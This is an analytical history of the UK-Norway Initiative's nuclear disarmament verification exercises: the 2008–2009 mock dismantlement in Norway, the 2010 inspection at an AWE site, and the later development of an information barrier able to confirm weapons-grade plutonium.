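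If the host tampers with only one of the ten units, examining more of them doesn't reduce the risk that the inspectors will use the bad one. Even if they examined all nine of the others, the risk would be 10 per cent. Asking for 20 units instead of 10 would halve it. Checking the used unit afterwards would remove it, assuming perfect examination, but the partners ruled this out for the data-processing module.

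The assumption of perfect examination matters most. If each examination had only a 50 per cent chance of finding tampering, and the chances were independent, the host would do best by altering five units, and its probability of success would rise to about 23 per cent. The chances might not be independent, because inspectors who miss a well-hidden change in one unit will probably miss the same change in the others. If they can't detect it at all, the host can alter all ten units and be certain of success, however the inspectors choose which to examine. The same is true of a flaw in a commercial chip that every unit contains.

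The calculation also fails if the host can influence the choice or swap the chosen unit before the measurement. The partners had a similar problem in their December 2010 exercise, when they tried random selection on container seals. NORSAR's *Semiannual Technical Summary* (2012) records that the inspectors took one set of seals away and tested it to destruction, while the other set went into the facility for use. The selection worked, but both sides lost sight of the second set at points before host staff applied the seals. A randomly chosen unit therefore needs its own chain of custody until the measurement is over. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledged in 2015 that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction, and then keeping track of it, were "elaborate and time-consuming processes".

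### What the prototype could not confirm

A green light on the 2009 prototype meant that the container held enough cobalt-60 to register. The prototype could not confirm that an object contained plutonium, that the plutonium was weapons-grade, or that there was enough of it for a weapon. The barrier developed under the Trilateral Initiative had tested for all three. The new prototype tested for less, but it was an advance because the UK and Norway had designed it jointly.

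Some of these limits were temporary. Reistad and colleagues planned an improved prototype that could analyse more complex spectra and measure the ratio between isotopes. They considered practising on a mixture that included cobalt-57, a lighter isotope. After 2010, the partners developed a version that measured plutonium.

Mass was harder, for political as well as technical reasons. NORSAR points out that designers cannot build in a minimum mass unless the host has given some indication of the mass. Even a minimum reveals something about the weapon to inspectors, so a cautious host will want to set it low. But if a pit contained four kilograms of plutonium and the agreed minimum were one, the host could remove nearly three kilograms before the inspection and still get a green light. A higher minimum would prevent this but reveal more about the pit. The two governments would have to negotiate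 the figure before engineers could write it into the software.

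## 2008–2009: the inspection exercises in Norway

The partners wanted to find out how the parts of an inspection other than the information barrier would work in practice, so they staged two visits to a mock nuclear weapons plant in Norway. The players negotiated the terms of an inspection in December 2008 and carried it out in June 2009. The US Department of Energy had compared ways of monitoring dismantlement on paper in 1997, but the British and Norwegian players acted out the whole process, from a bomb's arrival at the plant to the storage of its pit.

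### Torland, Luvania and the Odin bomb

Norway played the Kingdom of Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and Britain played the Republic of Luvania, which had none. The partners had swapped their real positions as a precaution under the NPT. Torland declared that it would dismantle its ten remaining Odin bombs and invited Luvania to verify the dismantlement of one. The Odin was a gravity bomb, dropped from an aircraft. Høibråten gives its fictional yield as 30 kilotons, roughly twice that of the Hiroshima bomb. A cobalt-60 source stood in for its plutonium pit. Under the rules of the exercise, dismantlement would be complete once the pit was in a monitored store.

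Torland disclosed little about the Odin weapon. *The United Kingdom* (2012), a UK-Norway Initiative paper mainly about a later exercise, quotes Torland's declaration that ten Odins were in storage and that the Odin was "a plutonium-based atomic bomb". This limited the whole inspection, because inspectors can only confirm what the host has declared.

Cliff and colleagues describe four layers of agreement behind the inspection. The first was the real NPT. The second, the Portland Pact, was a fictional disarmament treaty between the two countries and had no written text. The planners wrote the third, a verification procedure that set out each side's rights and conduct, provided for familiarization visits and monitoring visits, and encouraged Torland to take extra steps of its own choosing to support its declaration. The players themselves had to negotiate the fourth and most detailed layer,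 the Framework Monitoring Agreement, in December. It described the dismantlement process and how the inspectors would monitor it.

The UK Ministry of Defence calls the scenario's agreement "non-reciprocal", meaning that Luvania would inspect Torland but Torland would not inspect Luvania. Two nuclear-armed countries in a treaty tend to moderate their demands because each knows the other will inspect its plants too, but Luvania had no such reason for restraint.

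Luvania also learned very little about the other nine bombs by following one, unless it had some say in choosing it. Persbo and Bjørningstad (2008) had wanted inspectors to have a firm right to pick some of the items they examine. Norway and the United Kingdom mention no such choice in their account of the exercise.

To make the scenario believable, the planners invented histories, economies and security worries for both countries, a timeline of Torland's nuclear tests, and fictional public information for the players to read beforehand. According to *Verifikasjon av kjernevåpennedrusting* (2009), a bulletin from the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority (Statens strålevern), they based the plant on existing buildings at Kjeller, near Oslo. The buildings belonged to the Institute for Energy Technology and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The planners' map had separate areas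 for weapons design, work on fissile material, high explosives and long-term storage.

The buildings were not high-security, and the UK-Norway Initiative later acknowledged that the players could simulate security only lightly. The planners also told both teams that the process was collaborative, and they did not treat the exercise as a contest.

### December 2008: negotiating the terms

A dry run in November, with staff from several Norwegian laboratories, showed that the planners still had a lot to do. Reistad and colleagues later called the dry run indispensable. In December, the players stayed in role from when they left the hotel until they returned. The Torland team drove the Luvanian team to the site, trained them in its access rules and gave presentations. The two teams then negotiated, toured the site and negotiated again.

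The tour covered the explosives stores, the area where weapons arrived and left, the dismantlement area and the places where the pit would be stored. The Luvanian leader had briefed the team to learn how the process worked, confirm each component's route, find weak points in the chain of custody and propose a fix for each, such as a seal or a measurement. The Luvanians had prepared at home and arrived with a clear plan. Torland's negotiators were more conservative. They tried to draw out what the Luvanians wanted, answered questions with presentations and referred some points to a higher authority.

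The teams had to settle practical matters such as whether inspectors could seal a room or a whole building, who would apply and break the seals, and which steps the inspectors could watch. They also had to plan for emergencies. If a fire alarm went off while the physics package was out of the bomb, staff might have to rush its container into storage, and the inspectors would need some way to resume tracking it afterwards.

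Torland refused one request that bears directly on the initialization problem. The Luvanians wanted to use the information barrier on the bomb outside any container. They argued this would strengthen the chain of custody by showing that the reading came from the Odin, not another item in the container. Torland suspected a ploy, and the Luvanians admitted they also wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape and outer casing. The British players thought a real host would decide such requests case by case but would probably refuse this one too, because of the proliferation risk.

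The inspectors' technical argument was sound. A host could put a dummy bomb and a separate piece of plutonium in a container, and the barrier would show a green light. Measuring the bare bomb would rule out that trick, but not the slightly harder one of hiding the plutonium inside the dummy. Torland's suspicion was also reasonable. A real inspector would be unlikely to admit to a second motive, so the host has to judge a request without knowing what the inspectors hope to learn from it.

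Torland preferred to call anything the two sides settled an "agreement in principle". Cliff and colleagues saw this as a way to keep an escape clause in case of later disagreements. Norway and the United Kingdom give a more sympathetic reason, that separately harmless pieces of information can become sensitive together. For example, if inspectors learned the weight of an empty container from one request and the load on a hoist from another, they could work out the weight of the bomb. A host that waits to see every request before committing can check for such combinations, but the inspectors go home without knowing exactly what they have been promised.

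Safety rules caused a similar difficulty. A plant that handles explosives and radioactive material has good reasons to limit what visitors do, but the players recognised that a host could use safety as an excuse to keep inspectors out. Persbo and Bjørningstad had recommended explaining such restrictions at the start so that inspectors would not mistake them for evasion. The Luvanians were also aware that Torland might give way on small issues to distract them from larger ones.

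The inspectors insisted on two safeguards at every point. If a seal on a door failed, for instance, a camera covering the door could help them find out what had happened. This mattered most during disassembly, when they could not be in the room. Two devices give less protection if the host supplies both, because a host able to tamper with one may be able to tamper with the other.

Torland set strict rules for the upcoming visit. Torland would cancel the whole team's visit if any inspector failed to hand over a prohibited item. An inspector who left for any reason could not rejoin that part of the visit. Luvania had its own station in the low-security area, where inspectors could use their own equipment, write reports and store things securely.

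A small group from both teams drafted the Framework Monitoring Agreement and sent it to the others for comment. Reistad and colleagues reported that the visit had far exceeded the planners' expectations, and that the prospect of an information barrier had been instrumental in reaching agreement. They also noted that "the devil is in the detail", and the agreement lacked detail in several places.

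There was no time for another round of negotiations before June, so the planners asked the British players what information was missing and replied with the minutes of an imaginary workshop. Many of the British players later admitted that they had not read the minutes, and some of the Norwegians found it hard to absorb a document they had not helped to write. Cliff and colleagues recommended that in future the players negotiate any such additions themselves. The partners had already assumed that engineers would trust only equipment they had helped to design, and negotiators likewise seem to trust only agreements they have helped to write.

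### June 2009: following the bomb

The monitoring visit lasted several days. Each morning the two teams met at the inspector station to go through the day's work before the inspectors entered the high-security area through a control point. Torland checked the inspectors' identities against short CVs they had sent in advance, took away their phones and watches, and searched the inspectors with a metal detector. The players also agreed to act as if the inspectors had changed into clothing that Torland provided. Torland issued numbered notepads and pens, and read the notes before releasing them. Inside, guards and plant staff escorted the inspectors, covers concealed sensitive equipment, and markings showed where inspectors could not go.

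Before dismantlement began, the inspectors had to confirm that nobody had hidden radioactive material in the rooms. They swept the rooms with hand-held gamma and neutron monitors, which Torland supplied, and put seals on the inside of the building. From then on they checked every person, container and piece of equipment that crossed the boundary in either direction. The only exceptions were sealed containers that Torland had declared to hold the bomb or its components. After dismantlement, the inspectors swept the rooms again.

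Using both gamma and neutron monitors makes it harder for a host to smuggle material past the inspectors, because lead, for example, stops gamma rays well but neutrons poorly. In this exercise, cobalt-60 stood in for the pit. It gives off no neutrons, so the players could practise neutron monitoring but could not test whether it would detect a diverted pit.

The bomb arrived in a transport container. The information barrier gave a green light, confirming that the radiation from the container matched Torland's declaration. The inspectors then had to stay out while Torland's staff took the bomb out of the container, removed the physics package from the casing and separated the pit from the explosives. Photographs published by NORSAR show the bomb coming out of its container and the pit visible inside it after staff removed a hatch.

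After each stage, the inspectors used the barrier to check the container that Torland said held the pit, and ordinary radiation detectors to check all the others. The other containers needed no barrier because, if they held nothing radioactive, they had no spectrum to protect. If the pit's container produced a green light and the rest gave off no radiation, the pit was presumably where Torland said it was. The inspectors then sealed that container and let the empty ones leave. At the end of each day the pit went into a secured interim store, and when the work was finished a vehicle took it to the monitored store.

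The inspectors used the barrier system four times and got a green light each time. On one occasion, with the pit in a blue barrel, they used both prototypes. Any strong enough cobalt source would have produced a green light, so the inspectors had to rely on the seals to show that they had measured the same object each time.

Torland provided the seals, which were ordinary commercial ones, so the inspectors needed to make sure it could not replace a broken seal with an identical new one. In the inspector station, shortly before using each seal, they added an adhesive full of glitter, which set in a random pattern that would be very hard to copy. They photographed the pattern, then photographed it again when they later checked the seal. Back at the station, they displayed the two pictures alternately in the same place on a screen, where any difference shows up as a flicker that people notice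 easily.

Norway and the United Kingdom found this method, called blink comparison, very effective, although the participants disagreed about relying on human judgement and thought that automation was worth considering. Luvania depended least on its host in this part of the inspection, because it used its own glitter and software. However, the inspectors could not take their own equipment into the plant, so they presumably had to use Torland's camera.

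The surveillance cameras were simulated, and the teams placed them only where Torland considered the view harmless, such as ceilings and exits that it had agreed not to use during dismantlement.

To support its claim that the object was an Odin, Torland handed over censored documents containing a short history of the weapon, with serial numbers, dates and signatures. Other documents gave some of its dimensions. Before dismantlement, Torland also let a few inspectors see the outer casing, and the inspectors could check some of the dimensions and serial numbers against the objects themselves. The Luvanians therefore got part of the visual inspection they had wanted in December, but not the measurement.

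### What went wrong

Some of the seals started to peel off the painted walls, and an inspector who finds a loose seal can't easily tell weak glue from tampering. Seals in awkward places were hard to photograph, and there were so many seals that applying and checking them took a great deal of time. The vehicles were almost impossible to seal to the inspectors' satisfaction, which left a gap while the pit was moving between buildings. Høibråten concluded that certain types of seal were not fit for purpose. Norway and the United Kingdom thought new ideas were needed for periods longer than a few days, since a host with a government's resources would have time to exploit any weakness.

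Cliff and colleagues suggested researching tamper-indicating enclosures, such as a box around a piece of equipment or an outer pack around a container. An inspector could then check one enclosure instead of dozens of separate seals.

The covers that protected Torland's secrets created another gap in the inspection. Some covers hid tools that workers needed for the dismantlement, so the inspectors could neither look at the tools nor seal them. A cover could also have hidden a shielded container for carrying the pit away, or a shielded source for faking a reading later. The partners did not find a solution.

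At one point somebody disturbed some of the seals, and notional camera footage showed that an employee who had not been briefed about the exercise had pulled on a door. Cliff and colleagues present this as evidence that cameras make a useful second layer of defence. It does illustrate why the inspectors had asked for one, since seals alone would have shown signs of a possible violation without explaining them. But there were no real cameras, so the planners must have supplied the explanation themselves, and the incident cannot show how well a camera would have worked. It is better evidence of how easily an innocent person can set off an alarm, which would happen much more often in a working plant with many staff.

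Torland also had too few people. Guards and plant staff both escorted the inspectors, and the plant staff were confused about their responsibilities because they also had to help with the inspection. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts. One suggestion afterwards was to give some staff only escort duties and others only technical support, so that each could learn the parts of the agreement that concerned them. That might require even more staff. In a building that can hold only a limited number of people, more staff would leave room for fewer inspectors and slow the work.

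The inspectors also criticised themselves for rushing to complete their tasks when they should have stepped back and considered how a host might cheat in that particular building. Drawings of the site would not have been enough for this, because they were unlikely to show the building in enough three-dimensional detail. Inspectors can check a building much more easily if they can walk all the way round it, while one under a heavy mound of earth could contain hidden cavities.

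### Who took the measurements

Accounts of the exercise differ on how far Torland lost control of the measurements. The two sides had agreed that Torland's staff would take every measurement under the inspectors' supervision, which would prevent the inspectors from measuring anything Torland had not approved. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge that the shortage of hosts gave some inspectors "the opportunity to perform unsupervised measurements". But Cliff and colleagues report that, because of misunderstandings, Torland allowed the inspectors to take all the measurements themselves and so "lost control over a major aspect of the verification process".

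The word "all" is hard to reconcile with one photograph that NORSAR published. According to its caption, a host representative is using the information barrier on the bomb in its transport container while an inspector watches. The photographer may have posed the picture, or the hosts may have operated the barrier and left the other instruments to the inspectors. Cliff and colleagues' account still deserves weight, because VERTIC observed the exercises and had less reason than the governments to play down a lapse. The hosts probably followed the plan at least some of the time and lost control more often than the governments' wording suggests.

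The lapse did no harm in Norway because the bomb was a mock-up. At a real plant, the information barrier would still have hidden its data no matter who operated it, but an inspector left alone with a warhead container and an ordinary gamma monitor might have learned something about the material inside. Torland declared itself satisfied that it had not compromised its national security, but the Norwegians playing Torland had no weapon secrets of their own and could not easily judge this.

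### How the bargaining power shifted

In December the inspectors had a slight advantage. They reminded Torland that it had invited them and that success depended on its cooperation. They also said they would accept only a plan that could withstand international scrutiny. Because the agreement was non-reciprocal, Torland could not make demands in return. It had to show that it was cooperating, and it made concessions wherever national security and non-proliferation were not at stake.

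By June the British players felt that the pressure had shifted from Torland to Luvania, which now had to show that it could carry out the inspection it had negotiated. Luvania's team became more aware that other countries would examine its conclusions, and thought that Luvania's reputation would suffer badly if it later turned out that Torland had fooled it. Luvania had earlier used the same argument to put pressure on Torland.

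Both sides had thought most issues were settled, but they still had a lot to negotiate, including drawings of the site, photographs of inspectors inside it, measurements of the weapon, serial numbers and the surfaces that seals would stick to. Torland became firmer as the Luvanians kept asking for more than the original agreement covered. It could now refuse by pointing to the agreement, whereas in December a refusal would have made it look uncooperative.

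This makes Torland's "agreements in principle" look more useful to a host than they did at first. Inspectors have the most leverage before they accept a plan, while they can still reject it. A host that postpones the details until the inspection is under way will settle them when the inspectors are under pressure to finish. Whether or not the Norwegian players intended this, a real inspecting government would do well to insist on the details early or a second visit before the monitoring begins. The British players said afterwards that a second visit would have been useful.

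The evidence for the shift is fairly weak, since it comes from the players' own impressions of a single exercise. The planners may also have contributed to the shift by supplementing the agreement with minutes that many players hadn't read. But the explanation is plausible, and it would apply to any inspection in which one side has invited the other.

### What the inspectors could and could not conclude

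In their report at the end of the visit, the Luvanians said that they had been able to use every technique they thought necessary to keep an unbroken chain of custody, that the information barrier had worked each time, and that Torland's cooperation had been "exemplary". They could therefore confirm "with a high degree of confidence" that the objects declared to be the Odin and its containers had moved through the declared dismantlement process. Torland replied that the inspectors' requests had been reasonable and agreed that the technology needed further development to identify an Odin.

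In their conclusion, the inspectors expressed confidence about what had happened to the objects that Torland had declared to be the Odin, but they did not say that the declaration was true. Norway and the United Kingdom state that none of the measures could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. The two countries had not intended the exercises to solve the initialization problem, which remained unsolved.

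The inspectors had set out to establish that the item was really an Odin and that it had been dismantled. The second aim depended on the first. A dummy with the right casing and serial number, some plutonium inside and a matching history would have passed every check that Luvania made, and Torland would have kept all ten of its bombs.

The documents could not prove that a weapon was genuine, because a host can forge them. Norway and the United Kingdom thought they had limited value unless inspectors could link them to measurements. The two countries planned to make the information barrier check the plutonium's grade and whether its mass exceeded a minimum, which would make a dummy more expensive to build. Even then, they expected the barrier to show only that an object was consistent with a nuclear weapon. Persbo and Bjørningstad had pointed out before the exercises that inspectors may be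 able to identify a fake with fairly high certainty, yet have no way of proving that a weapon is genuine.

The inspectors' high confidence in the chain of custody also needs qualifying, because nobody tried to cheat. Unlike the organisers of Field Test 34, those of the Norwegian exercise planted no fakes, so they could not measure how often the seals and sweeps would have caught a diversion. The inspectors correctly concluded that the pit had reached the store, but that conclusion would have been correct however poor their methods were.

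The Luvanians also counted Torland's helpfulness among their reasons for confidence. Cooperation makes an inspection easier, but it is weak evidence of honesty, because a cheating host also has good reason to help wherever helping does it no harm. The Luvanians had considered that possibility themselves in December. Relations between the teams became friendlier as the work went on, as they often do in real inspections. Norway and the United Kingdom thought this could help build trust, provided the inspectors kept their professional detachment.

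The participants identified several moments when Torland might have removed material or substituted a fake. Norway and the United Kingdom argue that a host could not have planned for these opportunities and that they were unlikely to recur, and they question whether a host would take the risk. This argument is plausible for a single bomb, but Torland had ten. After watching inspectors follow two or three of them, it would know the inspectors' habits and where they tended to lose sight of the container. The host also controls the building, the staffing and the timetable, so it could make some of the opportunities recur.

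The exercise was also limited because the players only pretended to authenticate and certify the equipment. Torland supplied everything the inspectors used inside the plant, including the monitors for the sweeps, and the scenario assumed that both sides had checked it all and found it genuine. The engineers who designed the information barrier had worked on part of this problem, but the inspectors in June did not have to establish that the machine worked as claimed. If it had not, its four green lights would have proved nothing. The inspectors' confidence therefore depended on a step that the exercise left out. Cliff and colleagues say the planners omitted it because it was so difficult.

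Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that it should be possible to keep a chain of custody with a high degree of confidence once the technology was good enough, and that a country without nuclear weapons could feasibly contribute to that part of the work. The British participants said the Norwegians had challenged some of their long-standing opinions. But since nobody knew how to establish that a warhead was genuine, the two governments said the role of a country like Norway in that task was "unclear".

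## December 2010: Norwegian inspectors at a British weapons site

Players in the earlier exercise in Norway could simulate security only lightly, and the partners thought its safety rules had also been weaker than those at a real weapons plant. They therefore arranged a shorter exercise that concentrated on security and safety. Over three days in December 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a mock storage building at one of AWE's sites in Britain.

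The partners kept the fictional treaty, its documents and the ten Odin bombs, but each country now played a state like itself. Experts from AWE and the Ministry of Defence played Torland, the nuclear-armed host, and Norwegians played Luvania's inspectors. Some of the Norwegians had inspected for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons or worked on nuclear safeguards, the checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Others had played the hosts in the earlier exercise in Norway.

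The planners also changed the host's attitude. In the earlier exercises they had told both teams to collaborate. According to the UK-Norway Initiative, this time they described Torland as putting security first, inexperienced with inspections, and "reactive rather than proactive". Its players were to comply with the agreement only where it did not conflict with safety, security or non-proliferation, and to discuss options only in principle. The planners expected a confrontation and accepted that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied. They would count the exercise a success if it fully explored how security affects an inspection, even if the inspection itself went badly.

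### Articles I and II on an AWE site

The building stood in a low-security area of the site and had no connection with dismantling British warheads. AWE's security and facility staff set up checkpoints and controls like those a typical weapons complex might use, so the inspectors could experience the routines of a weapons plant without entering one. The joint planning team was satisfied that this met both countries' obligations under Articles I and II.

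The exercise brought back a risk that the partners had avoided in 2008 by swapping roles: Norwegian inspectors might learn what was sensitive from what British experts refused. Torland's strictness probably reduced this risk. A host that withheld only what it had to might have revealed more, but Torland withheld floor plans, container details and transport timetables alike, so the inspectors could learn little from any single refusal.

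### The first day: requests and refusals

The exercise covered a familiarisation visit, which inspectors make to prepare for later monitoring. Its subject was the "storage/receipt facility", the first building in Torland's dismantlement process. Norway and the United Kingdom list the inspectors' tasks:

- to understand the relevant processes, routes and buildings by getting into this one;
- to become familiar with the types of container;
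- to consider how to seal the containers, and try out some seals;
- to consider how to use a radiation detector with an information barrier;
- to consider a strategy for monitoring a future dismantlement;
- to keep the team safe and comply with the NPT.

The Norwegians arrived with draft procedures, an outline of their report and a health and safety plan. They expected a full briefing, access to every relevant area, and floor plans they could check for diversion routes, by which a host might secretly remove nuclear material. They also asked what work was done in the building and how weapons travelled to and from it, and wanted to confirm its location by GPS.

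Torland welcomed the paperwork but refused most of the requests. It regarded the layout of its buildings as part of their protection, so it released no maps or drawings. It would not describe its transport vehicles or timetable, or let the inspectors watch a weapon being moved. Nobody, including Torland's own staff, could take GPS readings on the site.

The two sides also had different ideas of what the building was for. Torland explained that it was an area set aside for inspections, not a long-term store. Torland would bring one Odin there in a container, and the inspectors' access would begin at that point. Torland would not say where the long-term store was. This made the initialization problem harder, because a host could prepare a dummy in the store and deliver it to inspectors who did not know where it came from.

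The inspectors wanted to measure the weapon as early in the process as possible, and they asked to see all ten Odins to confirm the declared number. Counting them would have partly addressed a weakness of the 2009 exercise, in which the inspectors followed one bomb and learned very little about the other nine. But they would still have been counting containers, and on the second day they saw only one container.

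To plan the measurement, they asked for the container's dimensions and construction, since its walls absorb some of the radiation. They also asked for a reading of the background radiation in the building. Torland agreed that any measurement of the weapon would need an information barrier. But it would not describe how the container was made, because it considered the container part of the weapon's physical protection. It also wanted tight control over any measurement of the dimensions. It worried that a background reading might reveal something about its operations, and suggested leaving that question to the engineers developing the joint equipment.

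Torland limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes because rules on both explosives and radiation applied to the building. It offered two visits so that the whole team could see inside. According to NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), Torland also had a security motive, since short visits by small groups were easier to manage. In Norway, the players had worried that a host might use safety as an excuse. Here Torland partly did so, and the inspectors had no good way to tell how much of the limit was necessary.

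Torland also insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment, to prevent the inspectors from taking covert measurements. The inspectors replied that both sides had to trust the equipment. For the trial of the seals, Torland agreed to let them choose seals at random, take some away for testing, and check the others once its staff had applied them. The teams ran out of time before settling how to handle the seal reader and its data.

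### The second day: inside the building

The inspectors spent the second day in a meeting building and went to the storage building one group at a time. Guards checked their identities, searched them, and took away cameras, phones and recording devices. Covers hid the parts of the site unrelated to the inspection. After a second identity check and search, the inspectors changed into protective clothing, which satisfied the safety rules and gave Torland extra security. Inside the building they had to stay on marked walkways, away from the walls and the container. When they left, Torland kept their notepads and gave them photocopies of the notes that its security staff had cleared.

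The measures surprised the inspectors, because Torland had mentioned only some of them the day before and had barely described those. The change of clothes also exposed a misunderstanding over the word "facility". The inspectors thought it meant the room that held the container and expected to have 75 minutes there, but Torland meant the whole building, including the changing area. If changing took ten minutes each way, for example, the inspectors would have lost more than a quarter of the 75 minutes.

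In the seal trial, the random selection of seals worked, but both sides sometimes lost sight of the chosen ones, even though Torland carried them in a clear plastic bag. Torland's staff applied and photographed the seals, and one inspector could then approach the container to check them. The participants found this "awkward", because nobody had designed the equipment or the escorting to make it easy. Torland had assigned extra escorts inside the building, but they still found the sealing hard to manage. The 2009 inspection had needed a large number of seals, so a procedure that was difficult with one container would be a serious problem in a full dismantlement.

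The inspectors found the safety rules more intrusive than they had expected. Explosives and fire regulations together limited how many people could enter, so the job took two visits instead of one. The regulations also split the team between buildings, which made it harder to communicate and coordinate.

### What the inspectors could not establish

The inspectors gained a general understanding of the building and its work, but they were not sure how that work fitted into the rest of the dismantlement process. They could not identify possible diversion routes, because they had no floor plans and could not explore the building or look into adjoining areas. They also knew too little about the container to judge how well the seals or the radiation detector would work on it.

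They could not rule out a faked measurement either. A host might, for instance, hide a suitable radioactive source behind a wall or under the floor near the detector, so that an empty container would get a green light. The 2009 inspectors had swept their rooms for hidden sources, but in 2010 Torland kept the inspectors away from the walls and put off the question of a background reading. Norway and the United Kingdom say that doubts about faking prevented the inspectors from developing a suitable inspection strategy.

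In an earlier, more favourable account, the UK-Norway Initiative told other NPT members in 2012 that the inspectors had completed their objectives, though with little confidence in the results. The two accounts are compatible if the inspectors only had to consider a strategy, since they could do that without finding one. But inspectors make a familiarisation visit so that they can plan the monitoring that follows, so the later, more critical account is the better guide to how useful the visit was.

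In May 2011, Høibråten concluded more hopefully that foreign inspectors should be able to enter a high-security facility if the procedures are rigorous and elaborate. The exercise provides only limited support for this. The inspectors got through the checkpoints and saw the container, but the checkpoints were simulated and there was no real weapons work to interrupt. Letting inspectors into a building is also much easier than letting them learn enough there to plan an inspection.

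### Why confidence fell

In June 2009 the inspectors had reported high confidence in the chain of custody. The partners compared the two exercises and concluded that a cooperative, proactive host could help inspectors and increase their confidence. This is plausible, but much else besides the host's attitude had changed between the exercises.

| | Norway, 2008–2009 | Britain, December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
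| Host's instructions | Collaborate | Put security first and react to requests |
| Site | Research buildings with light security | Mock high-security area on an AWE site |
| Scope | A preparatory visit, then monitoring of a whole dismantlement | A preparatory visit to one building |
| Host team | Norwegian | British |
| Inspectors | British | Norwegian |
| Inspectors' confidence | High | Low |

The host's attitude best explains the misunderstandings. Torland could have defined "facility" and described the checkpoints on the first day without revealing any secrets, and a proactive host probably would have. Attitude explains the missing floor plans and container details less well, because a friendly host with the same security rules would also have had to withhold them, although it might have looked for a substitute, such as letting an inspector walk around the walls. The UK-Norway Initiative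 expected security and safety to significantly affect even a cooperative inspection.

Those rules were part of what made this exercise more realistic, and the added realism may itself have lowered confidence. The Norwegian hosts had been guarding invented secrets in ordinary research buildings and could be generous, whereas AWE's staff were used to protecting real weapons. But the planners had also tried to make security as intrusive as possible, so it may have been stricter than a real host's would be.

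The two levels of confidence are hard to compare because the inspections differed in scope. The 2009 inspectors were judging whether declared objects had passed through a process they had already toured and negotiated over. The 2010 inspectors had to judge whether they understood one building well enough to plan for it, with no second visit to resolve their doubts. The 2008 visit would be a closer match, but it covered several parts of the plant.

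The inspectors' backgrounds also differed. The British inspectors in 2009 came from a country that builds warheads. After the 2010 exercise, the partners noted that the setting was especially unfamiliar to inspectors from a non-nuclear-weapon state. The Norwegians' experience elsewhere may also have raised their expectations. The participants described the visit as a hybrid of a routine inspection, which the two sides schedule in advance, and a challenge inspection, which one government demands because it suspects another of cheating. Torland had invited the inspectors, as in a routine inspection, but treated them more as a host might in a challenge inspection.

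In December 2011 the partners discussed their exercises at a London workshop with officials from twelve non-nuclear-weapon states and the United States. *The UK* (2012), the UK-Norway Initiative's report on the workshop, records delegates' comments that people from other cultures and with other backgrounds, personalities and experiences could produce different results. Delegates also warned that real inspections might be more hostile than the cooperative scenario.

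Two exercises cannot separate these four explanations (attitude, realism, scope and people). Even if each had only two settings, there would be 16 combinations, and the partners had tried two. To isolate the effect of the host's attitude, they would have had to repeat the British exercise with a more helpful host and the same building, task and rules. They would also have needed several teams, because one unusually suspicious inspector could change the result. The partners later used student exercises to study confidence under more controlled conditions.

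Higher confidence also isn't necessarily better founded. Nobody tried to cheat in 2009, and the inspectors took it on trust that their equipment was genuine. In 2010 the inspectors could not rule out a diversion or a faked reading, so their low confidence was the right judgement. A host helps inspectors if it raises their confidence by explaining its building, but makes them easier to fool if it does so only by being pleasant.

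### Lessons for later inspections

Norway and the United Kingdom did not want inspections to depend on a host's goodwill. In 2015 they argued that only "agreed, unambiguous procedures" could reduce the risk of either side changing its behaviour. They recommended detailed discussions well before any visit to produce written procedures setting out each side's rights and responsibilities. In Norway, Torland had benefited from leaving details until the inspectors were under pressure. Early agreement would make it harder for a host to do this.

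A nuclear-weapon state could draft general plans for managed access by itself, but it would have to agree on the specific ones with the inspecting country. It might also need its own regulators to approve changes to the plant's operations, which could take a long time. Without these plans, the host would have to improvise, and a host that is unsure what is safe to show will tend to restrict everything.

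The confusion over the building also showed the need for agreed definitions. Delegates at the London workshop suggested a glossary of dismantlement terms. They thought the Norwegians' excellent English had helped the collaboration. The two teams had still misunderstood each other, so countries with less of a common language could expect more trouble. A glossary would take little effort and need not reveal secrets. Torland could have defined its long-term store, for example, without saying where it was.

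The partners also thought that inspectors would probably need several preparatory visits. Inspectors who have never seen a weapons plant may not know what to ask until they have been inside one. After the first visit, they could look for weaknesses in their plan and return with better questions. But each visit would disrupt the plant and give the inspectors another chance to notice something sensitive. The workshop delegates discussed building dismantlement facilities designed for inspections, but thought they would probably cost too much.

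Perhaps the most useful lesson was that hosts should ask why each piece of information is secret. Heireng and Enger had already argued that a government can relax its own security rules but not the NPT. A host could, for example, share some information about a building's locks and guards in confidence and then change its security arrangements to compensate. It might be able to do the same with floor plans like those Torland withheld. The container is a harder case. Torland treated its construction as a matter of physical security, but its inner dimensions would also give inspectors an upper limit on the weapon's size.

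Norway and the United Kingdom suggested that countries might exchange such information and protect it from wider disclosure. This would suit two nuclear-weapon states better than Britain and Norway, because Norway has no weapons plants and so no comparable floor plans to offer in return. One-sided disclosure would need some other safeguard, such as strict rules on who could see the plans and where.

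Plant, citing private communications, reports that some Norwegian participants later called the exercise a real turning point, and that it convinced them that the security and non-proliferation problems their British colleagues had described were genuine. These are the recollections of unnamed people, and Britain had staged the restrictions that persuaded them, so their account does not show that every restriction was necessary. But it suggests that a frustrating inspection could still improve relations between the partners, even though the Norwegians, in their role as Luvanian inspectors, had little confidence in what Torland had shown them.

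## 2010–2016: an information barrier for plutonium

When the partners reported to the NPT Review Conference in 2010, their information barrier could recognise only stand-ins for plutonium. By 2015 it could confirm in a laboratory that a sample contained plutonium and that the plutonium was weapons-grade. The partners had tested it on real plutonium and written its software in two programming languages to compare how hard each version was to check.

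### What plutonium-240 reveals

Reactors make plutonium-239 when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. Some of the plutonium-239 then absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, so the proportion of plutonium-240 rises the longer the fuel stays in the reactor.

Weapon designers want as little plutonium-240 as possible because its nuclei sometimes split on their own and release neutrons. A stray neutron can start the chain reaction before the explosives have finished crushing the pit, which makes the explosion much weaker. Plutonium-240 builds up while fuel is in a reactor, so states that make plutonium for weapons take the fuel out early. Power companies leave it in for years to get more energy from it. Weapons-grade plutonium usually contains less than about 7 per cent plutonium-240, while plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel often contains more than 20 per cent.

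A low proportion is good evidence that the plutonium was made for weapons, but much weaker evidence that the object in the container is a weapon, because a lump of plutonium metal from a military store would give the same result.

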